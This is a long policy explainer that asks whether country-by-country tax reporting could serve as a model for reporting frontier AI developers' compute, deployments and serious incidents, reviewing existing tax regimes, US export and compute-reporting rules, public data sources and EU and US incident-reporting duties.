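# Country-by-country reporting for frontier AI: would it help oversight?

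## What is country-by-country reporting, and what would an AI version contain?

Country-by-country reporting is a disclosure rule for multinational companies. Once a year a company fills in a standard table with a row for each country where it operates and columns for revenue, profit, tax, staff and a few other items. Governments designed the table to help them spot companies that book their profits where tax is low. Tax authorities have exchanged these tables in confidence since 2018, and the European Union and Australia now make large companies publish versions of them.

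The companies that build the most capable AI models also work across borders. A developer may be based in one country, train its models on chips in a second and sell access to them in a hundred more, while each government sees mainly what happens in its own country. In principle, the developer could file a similar table, listing computing power, model use and serious incidents instead of revenue, profit and tax. Whether this would help depends on how closely the AI problem resembles the one that governments created the tax table to solve.

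### Profit shifting

Profit shifting means recording profit in a low-tax country although the activity that earned it took place elsewhere. For example, a company sells software in Country A, where profit is taxed at 25%. Customers there pay it €100 million a year, and its staff, offices and servers cost €60 million. That leaves a profit of €40 million and a tax bill of €10 million. The company then sets up a subsidiary in Country B, where the rate is 5%, and transfers the software's trademark to it. The subsidiary charges the business in A a royalty of €35 million a year to use the trademark.

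The business in A now earns €5 million and pays €1.25 million in tax, while the subsidiary in B earns €35 million and pays €1.75 million. The group's total tax bill has fallen from €10 million to €3 million, although nothing has changed for the customers or the programmers.

The tax authority in A can see the royalty, which is a cost in the local accounts. The €35 million is a transfer price, meaning a price that one part of a group charges another. The authority has to judge whether it is fair, meaning roughly the price two unrelated companies would have agreed. The local accounts are little help, because they do not show that the subsidiary in B has four employees or that most of the group's profit ends up there. A business with €100 million of sales and €5 million of profit looks like any other with thin margins. An inspector could ask the authority in B for these details, but would first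 need some reason to pick this company out of thousands.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes much of the world's tax guidance, describes the same problem. According to its *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*, a lack of good data made it hard for authorities to assess transactions between linked companies and even harder to audit them. Comparing the two countries in the example makes the pattern easy to see.

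| € million, except employees | Sales to customers | Sales to other group companies | Profit before tax | Tax | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Country B | 0 | 35 | 35 | 1.75 | 4 |

This pattern doesn't prove wrongdoing, though, because the trademark might really be worth that much. When Australia published its first reports, the responsible ministers invited the public to look for this mismatch between profits and workers and assets, but added that it need not mean anyone had broken the law (Leigh and Mulino, 2026, *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight*). An inspector can use the table to decide where to look, but can't tell from it alone whether anything is wrong.

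One such row appears in the Australian release, where Apple reported nearly $37 billion of income in Singapore and a tax rate there of 9.4%. *Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026), a statement from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, adds that almost 90% of Apple's revenue in Singapore came from dealings with other Apple subsidiaries. The coalition treats this as proof of accounting games. The figures alone don't prove that, but they are a very good reason to ask questions that an authority with only the accounts of Apple's Australian subsidiary would not have known to ask.

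### The confidential report

Country-by-country reporting came out of Base Erosion and Profit Shifting (BEPS), a joint project of the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. Under the project's Action 13, set out in the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015), large companies prepare three documents: a master file about the group, a local file about the business in a given country, and the country-by-country report. The regime has run since 2016 and covers groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, though countries outside the euro area set their own equivalents. In the United States, the threshold is $850 million and companies file the report with the Internal Revenue Service as Form 8975, according to the accounting firm RSM US's *Public country-by-country reporting puts U.S. multinationals under scrutiny* (2026).

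For each country, the company reports its revenue, profit before tax, income tax paid, income tax accrued, number of employees, stated capital, retained earnings and tangible assets. Tax paid is the cash that left the company during the year, and tax accrued is the charge in its accounts. The two can differ widely in a given year. The company splits revenue into sales to outsiders and sales to other parts of the same group. In the example above, the two revenue columns add up to €135 million although customers paid only €100 million, and the split shows that the other €35 million came from sales within the group. The company also names each subsidiary and says what it does.

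Under the OECD's rules, the group's ultimate parent files one report with the tax authority of its own country. That authority automatically sends it to the tax authority of every country in the table where the group has a resident company. The company therefore files only once, and the authority in Country A receives the row for Country B without first having to suspect a problem. The OECD's model law also includes a backup filing duty that countries can adopt.

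Each pair of governments needs a legal basis for exchanging reports. Under the main multilateral agreement, two countries can exchange them only when both have the underlying tax convention in effect, have filed the required notifications and have named each other as partners. Countries took years to build this network. The first exchanges took place in June 2018, and about 120 jurisdictions now have the filing duty in law. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025) counted more than 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of countries.

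A government that wants to receive the reports must keep them confidential and show that it can ensure their "appropriate use". In practice, that means using them for high-level risk assessment, to decide which companies to audit and what the auditors should look at. In *Diving into the Differences Between Tax Transparency Regimes*, an analysis for the Washington think tank Tax Foundation, Ashraf stresses that the OECD never meant the report as a public measure of tax avoidance.

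### The public versions

Public country-by-country reporting began with banks. *Article 89 Country-by-country reporting*, a short rule in a 2013 European Union directive on bank supervision, requires every bank to disclose six items for each country where it has an establishment. Banks published their names, activities, turnover and staff numbers from July 2014. They were to add profit, tax and public subsidies from January 2015, but first the largest banks had to give those three figures to the European Commission in confidence, so that it could judge whether publishing them would do economic damage. The rule also requires auditors to check the figures.

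For other industries, the main step was the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2101* (2021), which applies to groups with revenue above €750 million in each of two consecutive years. They must publish their reports within twelve months of the end of the financial year. Member states had until June 2023 to write the directive into national law. It applies to financial years that begin on or after 22 June 2024, so most companies publish for the first time in 2026. Romania started a year or more before the rest. The campaign group Fair Tax Foundation had tracked 741 reports from 650 multinationals by the end of September 2026, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Public country-by-country reporting (pCbCR)*. The European Commission must review the regime by June 2027.

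Australia passed its law on 29 November 2024, according to Treasury Ministers' *Public Country by Country reporting jurisdictions now settled* (2024), and applied it to financial years from 1 July 2024. The law covers groups with worldwide income of at least A$1 billion, including at least A$10 million from Australia. The Australian Taxation Office published the first 382 reports on 12 November 2026 and expects many more in May 2027.

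The four regimes ask for overlapping figures, but no two ask for the same set.

| Figure for each country | OECD report (confidential) | EU banks (public) | EU multinationals (public) | Australia (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Split: outsiders and own group | One total | One total | Split: outsiders and own group |
| Profit or loss before tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income tax | Paid and accrued | One figure | Paid and accrued | Paid and accrued, with reasons for an unusual rate |
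| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tangible assets | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stated capital | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accumulated earnings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Public subsidies | No | Yes | No | No |
| Countries that get their own row | All | All | EU members and countries on an EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions | Australia and 40 named jurisdictions |

Under the EU directive, a company may combine every country outside the two named groups into a single residual line, the last row of the table. *Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026) describes the travel company Booking Holdings as one of its cases. The company's report for 2023 gives Austria its own row, with $12 million of revenue and 35 employees, but puts $5.8 billion of revenue into the residual line. Singapore is on the Australian list, which the ATO's *Information disclosed based on jurisdiction*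 (2026) gives in full, but not on the European one, so Apple's Singapore row would disappear into the residual line in a European report. The Australian list leaves out Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

Australia and the EU also differ on who must report when the parent company is foreign. Australia places the duty on the parent. The EU cannot easily compel a parent in California or Tokyo, so it places the duty on the group's European subsidiaries and branches, which must publish whatever they have and say what the parent would not give them. Companies in the EU may also delay publishing commercially sensitive figures for up to five years, under a safeguard clause that most member states seem to have adopted. A similar report for AI would require the same choices about rows, duties and exceptions.

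### Compute, deployments and incidents

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust step by step until the model can write, program or reason well. This process, called training, runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the computing power it uses is called training compute. Once the model is finished, chips must run it each time someone asks it a question, which uses inference compute. Training happens in a few huge runs at a few sites, while inference continues for as long as people use the model, often in other places.

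Policy proposals have mostly dealt with training. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that companies that rent out chips check who their customers are, much as banks do. Their scheme excludes inference, though they note that it might become a policy tool later. An AI country report would have to include inference, because a country can host a great deal of it and no training.

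A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that a single system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so there are few such developers. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, laws usually set a threshold for training compute instead. South Korea's Framework Act does this, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). In an AI country-by-country report, the compute threshold would determine which companies must report, as the €750 million revenue threshold does for tax.

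A compute threshold is more contestable than a revenue threshold. Few people dispute that revenue above €750 million is a fair sign that a group is big enough to be worth auditing. Compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, which nobody can measure directly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute thresholds are a poor guide to risk and miss capable models that needed less compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours governing AI through its hardware, partly agrees, describing compute as a good proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier systems but not in some narrow ones. The objection has less force against a report that only gathers information than against a licence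 or a ban, because a harmless developer caught by the threshold would only have to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous developer is a worse fault, and a revenue test would not fix it.

The same paper points out that compute is difficult to report in practice because most AI development takes place on chips that the developer rents through the cloud. A report on compute therefore needs the data centre's owner to say where the chips are and the developer to say what it used them for, whereas a company's revenue and payroll are already in its own books.

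Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, business customers or the developer's own staff. A model that only staff use is easy to overlook because it isn't sold, but it may be the company's most capable.

A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that causes harm above a threshold set by law, or could have caused it. Criminals using a model to shut down a hospital's computers would presumably qualify, but a chatbot getting a date wrong would not. The most detailed existing rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that has signed the code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The report must cover, among other things, the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role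 and the root cause. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

### A specimen AI country report

No government or research group appears to have published a proposal for an AI report with rows for countries and columns for compute, deployments and incidents. The closest proposals organise their information differently. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that developers register each model with its size, training compute, hardware and evaluation results, so each row would be a model rather than a country. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share safety information with governments and one another. The rule ITIF commented on, from the US Commerce Department's export control office, would have given only the US government facts about models and large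 computing clusters. In a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies describe how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full.

The table below is therefore a hypothetical example based on the tax report. The developer and all the figures are invented. Compute is in billions of TPP (total processing performance), the measure of chip capability in US export rules. TPP is convenient because it can be added up across chips of different makes.

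| Country | Compute: installed | Compute: in use for training | Compute: in use for inference | Deployments: models on offer | Deployments: models in internal use only | Deployments: monthly users (million) | Incidents: serious, with harm in this country | Incidents: reported to this country's authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (headquarters) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
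| B | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole group | 9.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 5 different models | 1 | 172 | 6 | 4 |

The ultimate parent of any company that has trained a model above the legal compute threshold would file the table. The table would include chips the company rents, and the data centres' owners would have to supply the figures for those. The parent would file with one designated authority in its home country, which would automatically pass the table to the authorities of B, C and D. The OECD's reports follow the same route, and like them the table would be confidential at first. The exchange would need its own legal basis, because existing exchange relationships rest on tax treaties and cover tax information.

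The tax model's reporting schedule is too slow for AI. A European company that publishes at the deadline reveals its January 2026 figures in December 2027. Profits booked in a tax haven will usually still be there, but several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in two years. The specimen therefore assumes a report every six months, due within 60 days. That is still far too slow for an emergency, so the incident columns hold only counts, and companies would continue to send urgent notices separately, within days, wherever the law requires them.

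The incident columns also need a shared definition of a serious incident, whereas the tax report could mostly borrow its definitions from accountants. If each country set its own threshold, the 3 in row A and the 2 in row C would not be comparable. Some incidents would also belong in several rows, since a single cyberattack can do harm in thirty countries at once. The EU directive forbids companies to attribute the same activity to two jurisdictions at once, which is sensible for profit but would not suit such incidents.

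Row C shows most clearly what such a table might add. The country has no data centre for its government to inspect and no headquarters to visit, yet it has 60 million users and had two serious incidents that nobody reported to the government. This is plausible, because *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, in the jurisdictions it surveyed, no AI provider outside the EU was already under a binding duty to report serious incidents.

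Row B has plenty of chips and almost no users, but this mismatch is not a reason for suspicion in the way that the subsidiary with four employees and €35 million of profit is. Tax rules start from the idea that profit belongs where the activity took place, but no rule or principle holds that chips belong where the users are. A developer may train its models in B because electricity there is cheap. An AI country report could show governments how exposed they are to a developer's work, but they would need further argument, and probably further columns, before treating an unusual row as a sign that the developer had done something wrong.

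## What is already known about where AI compute sits and where models are used?

How much an AI country report would add depends on what governments and the public can already find out. They can find out quite a lot about compute, because advanced AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and a big data centre full of them uses as much electricity as a town. US export rules also reach chips made with American technology in much of the world, so the US government can see far more than other governments. It has twice planned to collect data close to what is in the compute columns of the specimen table, and dropped the plan both times. Model use leaves fewer traces, and most of the published figures on it come from companies that chose to release them.

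### The cluster reports

The first plan was part of an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, built or owned a large cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one job) report its existence, location and computing power. Companies developing the most capable models also had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

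Commerce began by sending a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that dropped below the thresholds would keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. Commerce would keep everything confidential.

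According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a company would have to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it had a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in about twelve days, although real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

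This is the closest any government has come to the compute columns of an AI country report, but the proposal's threshold applied to single clusters, whereas a country report adds up all the compute a company has in a country. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP, the unit used in the specimen table, so the 0.5 billion in row D would never have appeared as a cluster. A company could have owned half a million H100s, split evenly among ten unconnected sites in ten countries, without reaching the threshold anywhere.

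Only the US government would have received the reports, so the government of country B would have learned nothing from them about the chips in its territory. Commerce wanted the information largely to judge what the American defence industry could rely on, which is a different purpose from helping other countries oversee the developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the proposal.

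### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a much more ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly keep buying as before within those countries. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained nearly shut out. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, received an allocation of chips.

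The allocation was 790,000,000 TPP for each country. It covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and counted all the chips installed under it, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get no more for two years. To turn the figure into chips, one needs the TPP of a single chip, which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

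- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP for each chip
- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same TPP, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same allocation would have covered fewer of them.

A country's total compute could exceed its 50,000-chip limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a separate allowance for companies that passed its security checks, and their chips did not count towards the limit. The Bureau sized this allowance to stay about a year behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

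| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved local company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved local company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

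By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times its country's allocation, and several such companies could have operated in the same country.

Large operators from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. Approved operators could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

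In the specimen table, the invented developer has 9.0 billion TPP, of which 6.0 billion is at its headquarters in A. If A is the United States, the developer passes the 50% test, because only a third of its capacity is abroad. B has 2.5 billion TPP, or 28% of the total, so if B is outside the favoured countries, the developer exceeds the 25% limit and has four times what the 7% limit allows. D, with 0.5 billion, is at just under 6% and would pass. Nobody can calculate these shares from one country's records, because the denominator is the company's worldwide capacity. An AI country report would have had a definite use here, since a regulator would have had a rule to check the figures against.

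The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore asked for something much like those rows. Each approved operator would report on its chips, facility by facility, every 1 February and 1 August. It would list the types and numbers of chips it had bought, moved and installed, break down its total computing power, and explain which chips it had lost, scrapped or sold. An operator with the worldwide approval would also give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. A country report with only national totals would have been less detailed.

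But the duties fell on whoever owned the chips. When a developer rented capacity, the cloud company's accounts would have listed the chips but not necessarily the developer using them. The rule did bar approved operators from renting capacity to companies from outside the favoured countries for training the largest models, so operators would have had to know something about their customers. Even so, complete and accurate accounts might not have shown a government how much compute any one frontier developer was using.

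### US rules since May 2025

No company ever had to file those accounts. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Commerce Department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The first accounts would have been due in August.

The announcement left much confusion. A year later the audit office decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it could take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision would change little in practice because the office can't force Commerce to enforce anything.

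From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when the rule was rolled back, exporters were unsure whether the requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance confirming that it hadn't. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving that ambiguity.

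The guidance shows how little a location can reveal. Suppose a Chinese group sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia, and the subsidiary buys 2,000 advanced chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A count of chips by country would add 2,000 to Malaysia's total but would not show the parent company in China, which is the US government's concern. Rosenbaum and Levitt therefore advise exporters to look into their customers' corporate structure and find out where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

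On paper, an AI country report on the tax model would handle this case rather well, because the ultimate parent files the report and every row can be linked to it by name. But the parent in this example would file in China, so other governments would see the Malaysian row only if China joined the scheme and exchanged its reports. Washington would be least likely to receive reports from the companies that worry it most.

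Knowing who owns the chips is not enough either, because a company can rent chips that it could not buy. In November 2026 Commerce tried to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had never been enforced. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

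*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, far below the 100,000 of the 2024 proposal. Operators must add up the capacity of data centres that they run as a linked whole, even if the sites are far apart. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

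The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the transaction, so Commerce will have some record, either a licence or a report, of most large shipments to these five countries. Sales to Germany or Japan normally need no licence. For China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, so Commerce will also have records of those sales.

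Commerce therefore knows a fair amount about where many chips first go, but less about where they are two years later. Its export files don't show whether a developer used the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Commerce collects these records to keep chips away from China. A regulator in Brazil or Thailand who wanted to know what American developers were doing in their country would have to ask the US government, which has no duty to answer.

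### What outsiders can estimate

Everyone else has to work from public evidence. The best-known attempt is by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. To build its database of more than 500 clusters, it first ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", covering 2019 to 2025. A language model picked out the clusters mentioned in the resulting articles, and the researchers added others from public rankings and chip rental sites. They then looked up each cluster by hand to find its chips, owner, location and starting date. Where nobody had reported a cluster's performance, they estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of one chip.

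Epoch estimates that its database covered 10–20% of the computing power in the world's clusters as of March 2025, which would put the true total at five to ten times the amount listed.

Estimates of each country's share are even less reliable. Epoch AI believed that the overall distribution was broadly representative, but said that coverage varied because companies reported so unevenly. Suppose two countries had the same capacity, but the database included 20% of it in the first and only 10% in the second, because companies there announced fewer of their clusters. The first country would appear to have twice as much compute. The public data on China is also deliberately less precise. Epoch removed the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their figures to one significant digit to protect its sources, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000.

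Epoch has since replaced this database with *AI Data Centers*, a directory of individual sites. On 4 August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Each entry gives the site's power capacity, estimated compute, operator details, satellite images and construction timeline. This may already be enough for a government that wants to know whether someone is building a very large data centre across the border. It is much less useful for estimating a country's total compute, because it concentrates on large sites. It also covered no sites in Brazil, one of the five countries that Commerce singled out in November.

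Estimates of compute also need careful handling. A satellite can photograph a building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation, but not the chips inside. An analyst therefore has to infer the power supply from the equipment outside, the number of chips from the power supply, and the computing power from the likely type of chip. An error at any step carries through to the final estimate. If the cooling equipment suggests 100 megawatts but the site draws 80, the power estimate is a quarter too high. If the analyst also assumes last year's chips, but the operator has installed new ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity, the estimate of computing power per megawatt is half the true figure. These two errors partly cancel out, but others might add up. A satellite image also can't show how many of the chips are switched on or what they are doing.

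Satellite evidence is therefore more useful for checking a developer's report than for replacing it. If a developer told a government that it had 0.1 billion TPP in a country, and a 500-megawatt campus there was found to serve only that developer, even a rough estimate would show that the reported figure was far too low. But the estimate would not be precise enough to settle whether the true figure was 2.0 or 2.5 billion.

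### Energy reports from European data centres

The European Union already requires data centres to report each year, though for energy efficiency rather than AI oversight. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, who must report figures such as floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use. The threshold is low enough that a few hundred H100s and their servers would reach it. The first reports were due in September 2024.

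The results so far show problems that an AI country report would need to avoid. Many data centres did not report in the first round, so the totals for some countries were clearly too low. Figures for single sites are confidential, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the Union. The reports also do not distinguish AI from other computing. A data centre full of H100s can report the same electricity use as one that stores photographs, and neither has to disclose which AI developer, if any, is renting space.

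Still, the directive shows that a government can require such reports from hundreds of operators, not only from the handful of companies at the frontier. If the Commission also asked operators for the number and type of their AI chips, it would know the installed compute in every EU country without asking developers. It would still have to ask each developer how it divided its chips between training and inference.

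### Where people use the models

Someone usually has to file paperwork when an AI chip crosses a border. But when a person uses a chatbot, it is mainly the developer that has a record of where, because it can see the rough location of the connection. The public therefore depends on companies to release data on use by country.

Anthropic has released some of the most detailed figures on where models are used. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, it sorted a sample of a million conversations from its Claude consumer app by country. The United States accounted for 21.6% and India for 7.2%. Anthropic also compared each country's share of conversations with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel ranked highest on that measure, with about seven times the use expected from its working-age population.

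These figures are useful to economists but would frustrate a regulator. They are shares, and Anthropic did not publish the total number of conversations or users, so the Indian government could not tell whether 7.2% meant two million people or twenty million. The country figures also left out businesses that build Claude into their own products. A hospital or bank that relies on the model may well matter more to a regulator than the people who chat with it directly.

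In a January 2026 report, Microsoft estimated the share of each country's working-age population that used generative AI in the second half of 2025, including 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on how people use its own software and adjusts for people with other devices or no internet connection. The estimates cover AI tools in general, so they are good for comparing countries, but they don't show how many people in a country depend on any one developer. The deployment columns would add that information.

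OpenAI's large September 2025 study of ChatGPT grouped countries by income and gave no full list of users by country. OpenAI published its most concrete figure for a regulator because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the Union every six months. It reported about 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, up from 41.3 million in the previous six months.

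That is a single number for 27 countries and for one function of one product. The Act requires more of the biggest services. Once a platform or search engine passes 45 million users in the Union, the Commission can designate it as "very large", and it must then publish its user numbers for each member state. Social networks and online shops have been doing this for some time. European law therefore already requires large online services to publish the kind of figure in the "monthly users" column of the specimen table, although it wasn't written with AI models in mind and doesn't cover a model that a company offers only to businesses.

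The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by researchers led from Stanford University, scores AI developers on how much they disclose voluntarily. In the first edition, none of the ten developers disclosed how its users were spread across countries, though Anthropic, one of the ten, has since become more open about this. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with companies especially secretive about training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall may be due to differences between editions in the questions and the companies covered. Even so, it would be unwise to count on voluntary disclosure improving by itself.

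None of these sources gives regular figures on models used only by the developer's own staff. Developers must report incidents to some governments, but are not required to report them to many others.

A government that wanted to fill in the specimen table today would have to combine the following sources. The largest gap is in linking chips to developers, because those who count chips mostly don't know what the chips are used for.

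| Information | Who has it | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countries to which advanced chips first go | US Commerce Department | Fairly good where exporters need a licence or must report; weaker elsewhere and for later moves; not public |
| Sites and size of the largest data centres | Epoch AI | Public; 75 sites on three continents in August 2026; computing power is an estimate |
| Electricity use of data centres in the EU | European Commission and member states | Compulsory but incomplete; only totals are public; AI not separate |
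| Each developer's compute by country, for training and for inference | Developers and their cloud providers | Probably good in their own records; outsiders have only fragments |
| Use of Claude by country | Anthropic | Public shares of conversations in the consumer app; no totals |
| Users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU | OpenAI | Public every six months; one total for the whole Union |
| Share of people in each country who use any AI tool | Microsoft | Public estimate; no split by developer |
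| Models in internal use only, by country | Developers | No regular public figures |

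## Who must be told about a serious AI incident, and in which country?

Governments can roughly count chips without the developer's help, but they usually learn of an AI incident only when someone tells them. Victims often can't, because they may not have noticed anything or may not know that a model was involved. The incident columns of an AI country report would therefore depend on rules that require developers to report incidents and rules that determine which country an incident belongs to. Outside the European Union, there are few reporting rules and hardly any rules for assigning incidents to countries.

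### What a reporting duty needs

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* divides a reporting duty into four parts: an addressee (the body that receives the report), a trigger (the kind of event that a company must report), a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. It argues that if any part is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. European data protection law has all four. A company must report a data breach to a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine. If the law required only a "prompt" report, a company could justify any delay by saying it was still investigating.

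The main European and American provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | Fines |
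| EU AI Act, Article 75 (high-risk systems that developers build on their own models) | EU AI Office, which informs the provider's member state | Serious incident | As in Article 73 | Fines |
| California, SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New office in the state's financial regulator | Safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

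### The European duties

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even one based outside the Union (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is what comes out of training, and a system is a product built around one, such as a tool that sorts job applications.

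Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The article sets no fixed deadline, and the Code of Practice's limits of 2 to 15 days apply only to companies that have signed it. On 4 November 2025 the Commission also published a reporting form, whose fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers that haven't signed the Code can use the form too.

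The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act's remaining provisions generally began to apply, and these include the fines for developers of general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use for recruitment or credit scoring. It has all four parts of a working duty, but it applies to almost nothing for now because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to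 Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts Article 73 as in force, which is formally correct, although the article can hardly bind any provider until those rules start.

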